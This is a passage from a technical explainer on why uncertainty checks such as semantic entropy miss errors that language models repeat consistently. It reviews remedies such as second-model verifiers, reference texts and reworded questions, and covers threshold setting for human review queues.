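Tan and colleagues then tested several detection methods on four models. For each model and question set, they made two tests, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which all were inconsistent. Both tests had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, followed by the range on self-consistent errors across all four models and both question sets.

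| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. By the formula above, the 0.46 means that if all the self-consistent errors scored 0, about 92 percent of the correct answers did too.

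Token probability did somewhat better, but an answer that a model gives every time usually has a high probability too. The performance of P(True), which in this study asks the model about a single answer without showing it the other samples, fell less. The probes did best, though they scored 6 to 18 points lower on repeated errors than on inconsistent ones. Even the model's internal activations therefore separate repeated errors from correct answers less clearly, so Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model.

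These figures also show why semantic entropy can score worse on a better model. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. If the AUROC is 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC would be 0.78 for the small model and 0.67 for the larger one. The larger model makes half as many errors, but the check finds a smaller share of them.

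Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly found that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Consistency may even be a bad sign in some settings. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after controlling for the models' benchmark scores. However, agreement across related prompts differs from agreement across repeated samples.

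#### Why two results are above 0.5

Two of the eight AUROCs for semantic entropy on self-consistent errors are slightly above 0.5 (0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 14B on SciQ), which seems to contradict the q/2 formula. There is a possible explanation in the appendix of Tan and colleagues' paper. They used 15 samples to label an error as self-consistent but ten to calculate semantic entropy. If the ten were new samples, some could differ even though the first 15 agreed.

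For example, if a model gives a wrong answer 98 percent of the time, there is a 74 percent chance that 15 samples all agree on it. If they do, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of ten new samples differs, which gives the error a score above 0. A few errors like this would be enough to produce an AUROC of about 0.52, which is the result if 95 percent of the correct answers score 0 and 10 percent of the "self-consistent" errors score above 0.

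The choice of formula could have a similar effect. The 2023 version of semantic entropy doesn't normalize the cluster probabilities, so a set of answers that all fall into one cluster can still score above 0. Tan and colleagues cite both versions.

### How much depends on the test?

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has an 80 percent chance of giving a wrong one-token answer and otherwise gives the right one. The chance that it gives the wrong answer 15 times in a row is less than 4 percent. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a wrong answer rises to 94 percent, and the chance of 15 in a row rises to 40 percent. An office that samples at temperature 1, as Farquhar and colleagues did, would therefore find fewer self-consistent errors than Tan and colleagues counted.

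Faulty reference answers could also inflate the count of self-consistent errors, because a model that gives the right answer every time would be marked as consistently wrong. Such cases wouldn't become less common with larger models, so they could produce the same flat trend. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of the automatic marks with human ones and found one disagreement, but that comparison tests the marking rather than the reference answers.

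Comparing two models gives better evidence that faulty references aren't the main explanation. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. If most of these errors were correct answers marked wrong because of faulty references, two capable models should have agreed on them much more often.

#### Newer models

All nine models date from 2024. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven question sets. For 39 to 99 percent of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell in one cluster. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62.

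This confirmation is weaker than it looks because not all of the single clusters are self-consistent errors. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can put two answers that differ by one digit in the same cluster. They also calculated a graded score, von Neumann entropy, from the same similarities without forming clusters. The table compares the two scores for GPT-5.4.

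| Question set | Standard semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Amounts on handwritten bank checks | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.48 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the samples varied in a way that was related to errors, but the clustering discarded that variation. Because of this, the finding that 99 percent of errors in the summaries had a single cluster probably overstates how often the models repeated an error exactly. In the last two rows, even the graded score was close to chance, which is more like what self-consistent errors would produce.

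Token probabilities didn't reliably catch these errors either. Among errors where all the sampled answers fell into a single cluster, 21 to 56 percent, depending on the question set, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. So the basic problem persists in newer models, but this study doesn't show whether self-consistent errors still stay level as models improve.

### Why does a model repeat an error?

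Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they didn't test the causes. Other researchers have studied parts of the problem, and their results suggest that several causes operate at once.

#### Misconceptions and misleading associations

Semantic entropy can still work when a model has learned misconceptions from its training data. On TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, Aichberger and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 with an older OPT model. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, got only 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions with a newer kind of model that had been trained further to be more helpful. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but misconceptions alone can't explain why one score was good and the other close to chance.

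A model can also learn to repeat an error from data that contains no false statements. Wang, Dong and colleagues showed this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) by training small models on profiles of invented people. Each profile had six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated attribute, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They tested the models on people who weren't in the training data.

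Some detection methods worked well when ρ was 0, because the models had no basis for a guess, but most of them failed when ρ was 0.9. The surname then suggested an answer, and the models gave it confidently even when it was wrong for that person. The tests used token probabilities, attention scores and probes rather than semantic entropy, but a strong association should also make repeated samples agree. The Broncos answer may be an error of this kind, since orange is the team's best-known color.

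Wang, Dong and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5 and three other large models, using SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. For each question they took the most common of ten answers and measured how often the people, places and things in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often these appeared together, the more consistent the ten answers were.

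Correct answers could account for part of this pattern, because a true answer also tends to appear alongside its subject. The detection results are better evidence. For two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every method tested became worse at separating right from wrong answers as the association got stronger, and most were barely better than chance where it was strongest.

#### Errors on facts the model knows

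A model can be confidently wrong even when it has learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions and Google searches that a model consistently answered correctly in six attempts. They then asked the same questions after an irrelevant introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

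The models now got some of the questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues counted an error as "certain" if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were certain by this definition. The share varied by model and by measure of certainty, but certain errors appeared with token probabilities as well as semantic entropy.

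These percentages apply only to errors on facts the model knows, and passing a certainty threshold is a weaker condition than giving the same answer in every sample. The result still shows that confidence can depend on the prompt. Resampling with the same introduction would often produce the same error, even though the model answers the plain question correctly. An earlier false statement in a long answer may have a similar effect, as in Chakrabarti's study.

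Simhi and colleagues found that the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped more than random sets of errors did, so the errors were not just noise. The larger Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more so.

#### Training that narrows the answers

Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Several studies suggest that post-training makes the model's errors more consistent.

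Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and measured the share with the most common meaning. A model is calibrated if this share matches its accuracy, so that answers with a 70 percent share are right about 70 percent of the time. In more than 650 experiments with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

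Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how each training stage scores the model. Suppose a base model assigns 70 percent probability to its top answers, but they are right only 60 percent of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the mismatch. This requires the model to predict fairly well which answers it will give before it starts writing, which is more likely for a simple factual question than for a long calculation. Training that rewards preferred answers has no comparable penalty for being too consistent.

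If a base model is calibrated, repeated errors should be rare. Among questions it answers the same way 95 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of those answers should be wrong. Language models therefore don't inevitably repeat errors. But calibration is an average over many questions, so a calibrated base model can still be consistently wrong on a small group of them.

Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one with both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, and DPO trains it to favor the better of two answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, more so than the other two.

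Liu found a similar pattern by counting how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question formed a single cluster. For Qwen3 14B, the rate was 1.0 percent with the base model and 28.5 percent with the post-trained one. In a version of Mistral 7B trained in stages, it rose from 0 percent for the base model to 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. The effect was much smaller in some other models, including Tulu 3, which had a rate of only 0.5 percent even though it had also gone through DPO. The details of the training therefore seem to matter a great deal.

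Liu's figures don't directly measure repeated errors, because they include correct answers. The figures also come from grouping answers by shared word pairs, so they partly reflect more uniform wording. Liu also reports an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on the questions with one cluster, but this is true by definition, since every answer there scores 0 and every pair ties.

Simhi and colleagues' results support the same explanation with a more direct measure, first-token probability. Among errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, about 20 percent had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

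### Can training make repeated errors vary?

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it has a limited effect. In Liu's experiments, the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 62 percent at temperature 0.3 to 38 percent at 1.5. More variety doesn't necessarily improve detection either, because correct answers also vary more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* tested semantic entropy with three models on three question sets, and its results averaged 0.71 at temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, and 0.70 at 1.2.

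The paper's alternative is to change the model. It proposes two kinds of fine-tuning, both of which teach a model to express the same correct answer in different ways:

- Diverse SFT pairs each training question with several paraphrases of the correct answer. A language model writes them one at a time, and a judge rejects any set whose answers differ in meaning.
- Diverse DPO trains the model to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of nearly identical ones.

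The idea is that a model's responses to a question will vary only in wording if it has learned the answer, but also in meaning if it hasn't. The table shows results averaged over the three models and three question sets, and includes ordinary SFT for comparison.

| Version of the model | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 40% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.74 | 35% |
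| Diverse SFT | 0.75 | 39% |
| Diverse DPO | 0.75 | 41% |
| Diverse SFT, then diverse DPO | 0.76 | 39% |

Using both methods raised the AUROC by about five points, but ordinary SFT accounts for roughly half of that gain. Some of the rest may come from new errors, since the combined method lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69 to 61 percent. If the new errors vary between samples, they are easy to detect and raise the AUROC even if the original errors are as hard to find as before. The gain from Diverse DPO alone, about three points, is more convincing because average accuracy did not fall.

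The paper also reports the share of errors that fall below a threshold that leaves 80 percent of correct answers unflagged. Diverse SFT reduced this share from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on NQ-Open and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD. These figures seem too good for the reported AUROCs. Catching 81 percent of errors while flagging 20 percent of correct answers would normally mean an AUROC of at least 0.80, but the highest reported for diverse SFT on NQ-Open is 0.74.

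After fine-tuning, the nine samples for the Broncos question included silver and blue, deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. This disagreement would now trigger a flag, but none of the samples was correct, and the model's low-temperature answer changed from orange to crimson, which was still wrong. The training also changed "Water" on the electrolysis question to answers such as "Water solution" and "Water molecules", which a strict entailment judge might put in separate clusters.

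To benefit from the training, an office would have to use the fine-tuned model to answer the questions as well as to calculate the entropy. The paper also tested keeping the original model for the answers and using a fine-tuned copy only for the entropy. The AUROC then averaged 0.69 over the same models and question sets, slightly below the 0.71 from the original model's own samples.

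## What can catch errors that a model repeats?

Comparing a model's answers with one another can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. Even for errors that the model doesn't repeat every time, existing formulas seem to use most of the information these comparisons provide. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on answers already marked right or wrong to find the best possible use of the entailment scores between ten samples. On trivia and Wikipedia questions, the best existing scores nearly matched the network's AUROC. A check for repeated errors therefore needs other information, such as from a second model, an outside source or a different version of the question.

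### A second model

Different models may repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, so Tan and colleagues added a second model, the verifier, to an ordinary probe.

The verifier doesn't answer the question. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden state estimates whether the answer is wrong. If s₁ is the score from a probe on the first model and s₂ the score from the probe on the verifier, the combined score is

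score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen using questions with known answers. If the first probe gives an answer 0.2, the second gives it 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5.

Adding the verifier raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on a different question set, and from 0.79 to 0.87 when they were trained on SciQ. The combined score still detected inconsistent errors better than self-consistent ones for every model and question set.

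Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. Qwen's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

A small verifier from another model family added two points, even though its own probe was slightly worse than the first model's. With the large verifiers, most of the gain came from the verifier's probe alone, and a λ of 1 means the score didn't use the first model at all. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a stronger model, and less from combining two models.

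This could help an office whose commercial model doesn't expose its hidden states. The verifier works from the text of the question and answer alone, so the office could run an open model as the verifier and use only that model's probe. Each check takes one pass through the verifier and doesn't require generating new answers, but someone has to supply marked answers to train the probe.

#### Do models share their errors?

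Other studies find much more overlap than 9.6 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

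The overlap can be higher still in a specialist field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. One of these questions had nine wrong options, and all 37 models chose the same one.

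These results can be consistent with the 9.6 percent because they measure different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong. Tan and colleagues start from all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model answers correctly. If the second model is wrong on a share r of these questions, and gives the same wrong answer in a share a of those cases, then

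overlap = r × a

If a were 0.6, r would have to be 0.16 to produce an overlap of 9.6 percent. That seems low for questions that a fairly capable model always gets wrong, so a was probably smaller than 0.6, possibly because open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do. Tan and colleagues also counted a match only if the second model made the error consistently. To settle this, researchers would have to ask the same two models the same questions with and without answer options, and report r and a separately.

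The overlap is the more useful figure for a flag because it is the share of repeated errors that a comparison with the second model would miss. But 9.6 percent comes from a single pair of models, with the second five times as large as the first.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives less encouraging figures for 46 questions from GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions in Ding's main experiment, and at that rate it would be wrong on about 24 of these 46. Comparing its answers with Sonnet's would then miss around 40 percent of its errors, and comparing them with Opus's would miss around 25 percent. The sample is small, and some of the shared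 errors may be correct answers to questions with a faulty answer key.

A majority vote among models makes poor use of their differences. On the Colombian questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If disagreements are flagged instead, a person can look at a lone dissenting answer that a vote would discard.

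#### When to call the second model

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured disagreement between models from their answers alone. If D_self is the average distance between a model's own answers, and D_cross the average distance between its answers and those of other models, the extra disagreement is

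gap = D_cross − D_self

In the Broncos example, all nine samples are "Orange", so D_self is 0. If the other models' answers match "Orange" in a quarter of the comparisons, D_cross is 0.75 and the gap is also 0.75.

Using D_cross instead of D_self as the score improved error detection without extra samples. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. D_cross works best when a question has one correct answer that most models know. On summaries, where good answers can differ widely, the gap was a poor guide to quality.

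To save money, Xue and colleagues called the second model only for some questions. Their method accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely, flags it if they disagree strongly, and calls the second model only for cases in between. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, calling it on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the question set. The selective method kept 95 percent of that gain with 13.5 to 28 percent fewer calls, and 70 percent of the gain with calls on 40 to 49 percent of the questions.

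This rule saves money by accepting the most consistent answers without checking them, so it misses repeated errors. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the gap separated wrong answers from correct ones best when the model's own answers agreed, and less well as they varied more. An office that already reviews inconsistent answers should therefore use the second model on the consistent ones.

In the office example with an AUROC of 0.79, the 800 answers that nobody checks contain 44 errors. Suppose all 44 are repeated errors and the second model shares between 10 and 40 percent of them. Comparing one answer from each model would expose 26 to 40 of them. If the second model also disagreed with 10 percent of the 756 correct answers, the comparison would produce 76 false alarms.

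### An outside source

A reference text can expose an error that every available model makes. Manakul and colleagues tested this by replacing SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the first paragraph of each subject's Wikipedia article. The table shows the correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings, where 100 is perfect.

| Version of the check | Compared with samples | Compared with reference text |
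|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 78.3 | 85.9 |
| Entailment | 74.1 | 78.8 |
| Question answering | 61.1 | 57.3 |
| BERTScore | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Rarest token | 64.7 | 28.7 |

Only the two versions that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another gained much. The rarest-token version did far worse because a single paragraph contains too few words for useful counts.

For single sentences, the reference text barely changed the prompt version's score for finding false ones, from 93.4 to 93.6, but raised its score in the harder test for entirely wrong ones from 53.2 to 65.3. These figures cover all of GPT-3's errors, so they don't show how many repeated errors the reference text exposed. The experiment also supplied the right article for each passage, whereas an office would first have to find it.

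#### When the source is missing or wrong

A source can only be used to check claims it covers. Suppose the reference text on Maria Keller, the invented chemist, gives her birthplace but not her university. The prompt version would score a true statement about her university as unsupported, the same as a false one. If the software ignored claims that the text doesn't mention, a false statement about her university would pass. A safer design would add a third result, "not covered", and use another check for those claims.

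If the source is wrong or outdated, the check flags the correct answer and confirms the wrong one. This is most dangerous if the model learned its error from the same text or from pages that copied it. The agreement between answer and source would then not be independent evidence, but it could still persuade a reviewer to stop looking.

Another remedy is to give the model the source before it answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found that retrieval reduced errors overall but introduced new inconsistency, because the retrieval step is sensitive to the prompt. If a small change in the question brings up a different passage, the answer may change too.

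### A changed question

Resampling uses the same prompt every time, so it can't show that an answer depends on the wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by asking the question in several equivalent ways and also consulting a second model. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors that appeared only when an irrelevant introduction preceded the question, and asking the question without the introduction could expose some of them.

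Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on a larger scale in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, using 30 versions of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. They divided confident errors into those that at least one variation corrected and those that none did. They call the second kind "confabulations", although Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one sample to the next. Depending on the number of rewordings, 18 to 24 percent of errors moved from the uncorrected group to the corrected one. The groups became fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

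Even when rewording a question could correct an error, most rewordings didn't. For the median question in that group, Gemma answered 17 percent of the 30 rewordings correctly and Llama 13 percent. If the rewordings were independent, ten of them would have a 75 to 84 percent chance of producing the correct answer at least once. A flag could come sooner, since a different wrong answer would also show that the model's answers disagree.

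The errors that no variation corrected were also the hardest to fix by other means, including external knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that signals from inside the model were more informative about these errors than its output was, which is a reason to use probes.

#### Correct answers change too

Rewording is a useful check only if wrong answers change more often than correct ones. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi altered the prompts around multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options, and recorded each model's most probable option. That option changed at least once for about 20 percent of questions in TruthfulQA and more than 50 percent in Med-HALT, a medical set. Accuracy was 25 to 30 percent on both sets, but the models were consistently correct on only 15 to 20 percent.

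The middle of these ranges gives a rough estimate of how the changes were divided:

| | TruthfulQA | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that changed | 36% | 36% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 14% | 55% |

On Med-HALT, a changed answer would be a weak sign of an error. On TruthfulQA, correct answers seem to have changed more often than wrong ones, so the check would have been worse at finding errors than picking answers at random. This may be because TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, which a model may repeat more consistently than the truth. However, the models were mostly small and often wrong, and a stronger model's correct answers might change less.

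Ding found that shuffling the options also affected newer models. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order on only 56 percent of 48 GPQA questions, and its accuracy fell from 46 to 39 percent. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent, so at least two fifths of its correct answers became wrong. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but they suggest that part of a model's consistency on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options.

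Translating the question changes the wording more thoroughly, but the model can be less accurate in the other language. In tests by Datta and colleagues, models answered 79 percent of factual questions correctly in English and 36 percent in Hindi. Many disagreements between the two languages would therefore flag English answers that are correct.

#### Removing part of the question

A counterfactual check changes the content of the question as well as its wording. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a method that deletes parts of a question in two stages and measures how the model's response changes. The method's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95 with a Llama model on three sets of factual questions, but only 0.74 to 0.76 across three models on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

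The method works less well when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because correct and wrong answers then respond to the deletions in similar ways. It can therefore miss a falsehood that the model learned in place of the fact. The exact version also needs an alternative answer for comparison, and a model that repeats the same error in every sample doesn't provide one. The paper also tests a version that doesn't need an alternative. Trying every possible deletion takes many passes through the model, so a faster version first ranks the parts of the question and tests only the most promising.

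### One repeated error under all three checks

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi describe a Med-HALT question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has fever, chills and joint pain. Her doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, when it should have chosen amoxicillin.

Shuffling the options didn't expose the error, because the model chose tetracycline every time. A counterfactual version of the question could leave out the pregnancy. If the model still chose tetracycline, a reviewer would have reason to suspect that the pregnancy had played no part in the original answer.

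Whether a second model helps catch an error depends on how the office uses it. Llama 3 8B, the base version of the same model, also chose tetracycline on the original prompt, so comparing one answer from each would have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Its choice changed when the researchers shuffled the options, and that disagreement would have triggered a flag. A model from another company might have chosen amoxicillin on the original prompt, or it might have made the same error.

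A guideline on treating Lyme disease in pregnancy would contradict the answer. But a general page on Lyme disease may recommend doxycycline, a tetracycline, without mentioning pregnancy, and an automatic check could count that as support. The search therefore has to include pregnancy, or the check may confirm the error.

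## How do the flags work in a human review queue?

A review queue needs a rule that turns uncertainty scores into flags. An office can set a threshold and send a person every answer that scores above it. Or it can fix the number of reviews at, say, 200 a day and send the 200 answers with the highest scores.

A threshold produces a long queue on a day of hard questions. Reviewing a fixed number of answers keeps the queue the same length, but on a hard day some doubtful answers go straight to users because 200 others scored higher. It also works only in batches, because the highest scores aren't known until all the answers are in, whereas software can apply a threshold as soon as it has scored an answer.

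### Choosing a threshold

An office can choose its threshold with a few hundred of its own questions, once people have marked the model's answers to them. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, describe a simple procedure. The office picks a target error rate α for the answers that will get no flag. It then tries different thresholds on the marked cases and keeps the largest value of τ for which

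(wrong answers scoring τ or less) / (all answers scoring τ or less) ≤ α

The largest acceptable threshold produces the fewest flags. Phillips and colleagues use the rule to decide what a system should withhold, but it works just as well for deciding which answers a person should read.

The target should depend on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does. If a review takes 5 minutes and a missed error takes an hour to fix, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8 percent.

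The marked cases only estimate the error rate. If 300 of them score below the threshold and 15 of those are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. Picking the largest threshold that passes also makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by luck, so it is safer to check it on a second set of marked cases.

Errors that the model repeats across samples score 0, as most correct answers do. No review threshold can therefore bring the error rate among unreviewed answers below the error rate among answers that score 0, so targets lower than that are out of reach.

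Phillips and colleagues found this floor when they tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, semantic entropy could bring the error rate down to 15 percent only if the system withheld nearly every answer. Their graph shows actual error rates well above the strictest targets, partly because they count the model's ordinary error rate when a system answers no questions, even though nobody receives a wrong answer in that case.

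Adding a probe trained on marked answers lowered the floor, because the probe gave different scores to answers that all had an entropy of 0. The combination improved most results. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three question sets.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

A threshold fits only the settings, such as temperature, under which the office chose it. If a model has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.50. At temperature 0.5 it is 0.22, and at temperature 2 it is 0.64. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the question at the two higher temperatures but not at the lowest.

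The number of samples matters too. The table shows what a threshold of 0.4 does when a model gives a second answer 10 percent of the time.

| Samples | Times the second answer must appear to trigger a flag | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 32% |

An entropy threshold can become too strict or too lenient if it is reused with a different logarithm base. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, drew 15 samples per question and used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. They used base-10 logarithms, so these values equal 0.69 and 1.38 in the natural units that most other studies use. At 0.3, a question passes even if nine samples give one answer and six give another. At 0.6, a split of 4/4/4/3 passes. If an office copied the value 0.3 into software that uses natural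 logarithms, a question would pass only if at least 14 of the 15 samples agreed.

Changing the model also has a large effect. At the 0.3 threshold, Wienholt and colleagues kept 334 of 706 questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 499 with the newer GPT-4.1. They advise choosing a separate threshold for each model.

The type of work matters at least as much. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* measured how consistently three older models extracted data from published studies when researchers repeated the task in separate sessions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 91 percent consistent on background information and 57 percent on the studies' outcomes. ChatGPT-4o was 76 percent consistent on background information and 45 percent on outcomes. A rule that flagged every inconsistent output would therefore send a person 9 percent of Gemini's output on background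 information and 55 percent of ChatGPT-4o's output on outcomes.

Consistency can also be so high that a check has nothing to work with. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, describes a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32 percent of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. In another study, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. A consistency check would have flagged none of its answers, right or wrong. (The cases differed as well as the models, so the comparison says little about which model is steadier in general.)

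### An invented review queue

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions for an office and gets 200 wrong. When sampled repeatedly, it gives varying answers to 120 of those 200 questions and repeats the same error on the other 80. The flag catches 96 of the 120 inconsistent errors and none of the repeated ones. It also marks 80 of the 800 correct answers.

The office then switches to a better model, which makes only 30 inconsistent errors but the same 80 repeated ones. The flag still catches 80 percent of inconsistent errors and marks 10 percent of correct answers.

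| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 110 |
| Errors flagged | 96 | 24 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 89 |
| Answers that reviewers see | 176 | 113 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 55% | 21% |
| Share of all errors flagged | 48% | 22% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 12.6% | 9.7% |

Users are better off with the second model, since 86 errors get past the flag instead of 104. But the reviewers' work looks much less useful, because they now find an error in about one in five cases, down from more than half. They may start to skim, even though the flag works as well as before on the errors it can detect. This pattern is plausible for real models, because Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many repeated ones.

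The flag is still better than choosing answers at random. With the better model, reviewing 113 randomly chosen answers would find about 12 errors, half as many as the flag finds.

Reviewers now have time for 63 more cases. Lowering the threshold could find at most the six inconsistent errors that the flag still misses. Picking 63 unflagged answers at random would also find about six errors, including repeated ones. Random selection would take no more review time, and the office would learn something about the errors it has been missing.

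No threshold would reduce the error rate among unflagged answers to 5 percent for either model. At most 720 of the first model's correct answers can score 0, because the other 80 scored high enough to be flagged. The 80 repeated errors also score 0, so they make up at least 10 percent of the answers with that score. For the better model, the minimum is about 9 percent. If review is worthwhile when the error rate is above 8 percent, as in the earlier calculation, the office should read every answer or find a second check for the unflagged ones.

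All these figures optimistically assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone was 90 percent accurate. Those physicians weren't reviewing flagged answers, but the trial shows that people can fail to benefit from good information. If reviewers corrected only 80 percent of the errors in the first queue, they would fix 77 instead of 96.

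### Radiology tests that only withheld answers

Most tests of these flags measure what would happen if a system withheld the flagged answers. Wienholt and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 500 images with questions from a public benchmark, VQA-Med 2019, and 206 clinical images that the models had to diagnose. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and then grouped its own answers by meaning. A trained medical student graded a separate low-temperature answer, and two radiologists decided the uncertain cases.

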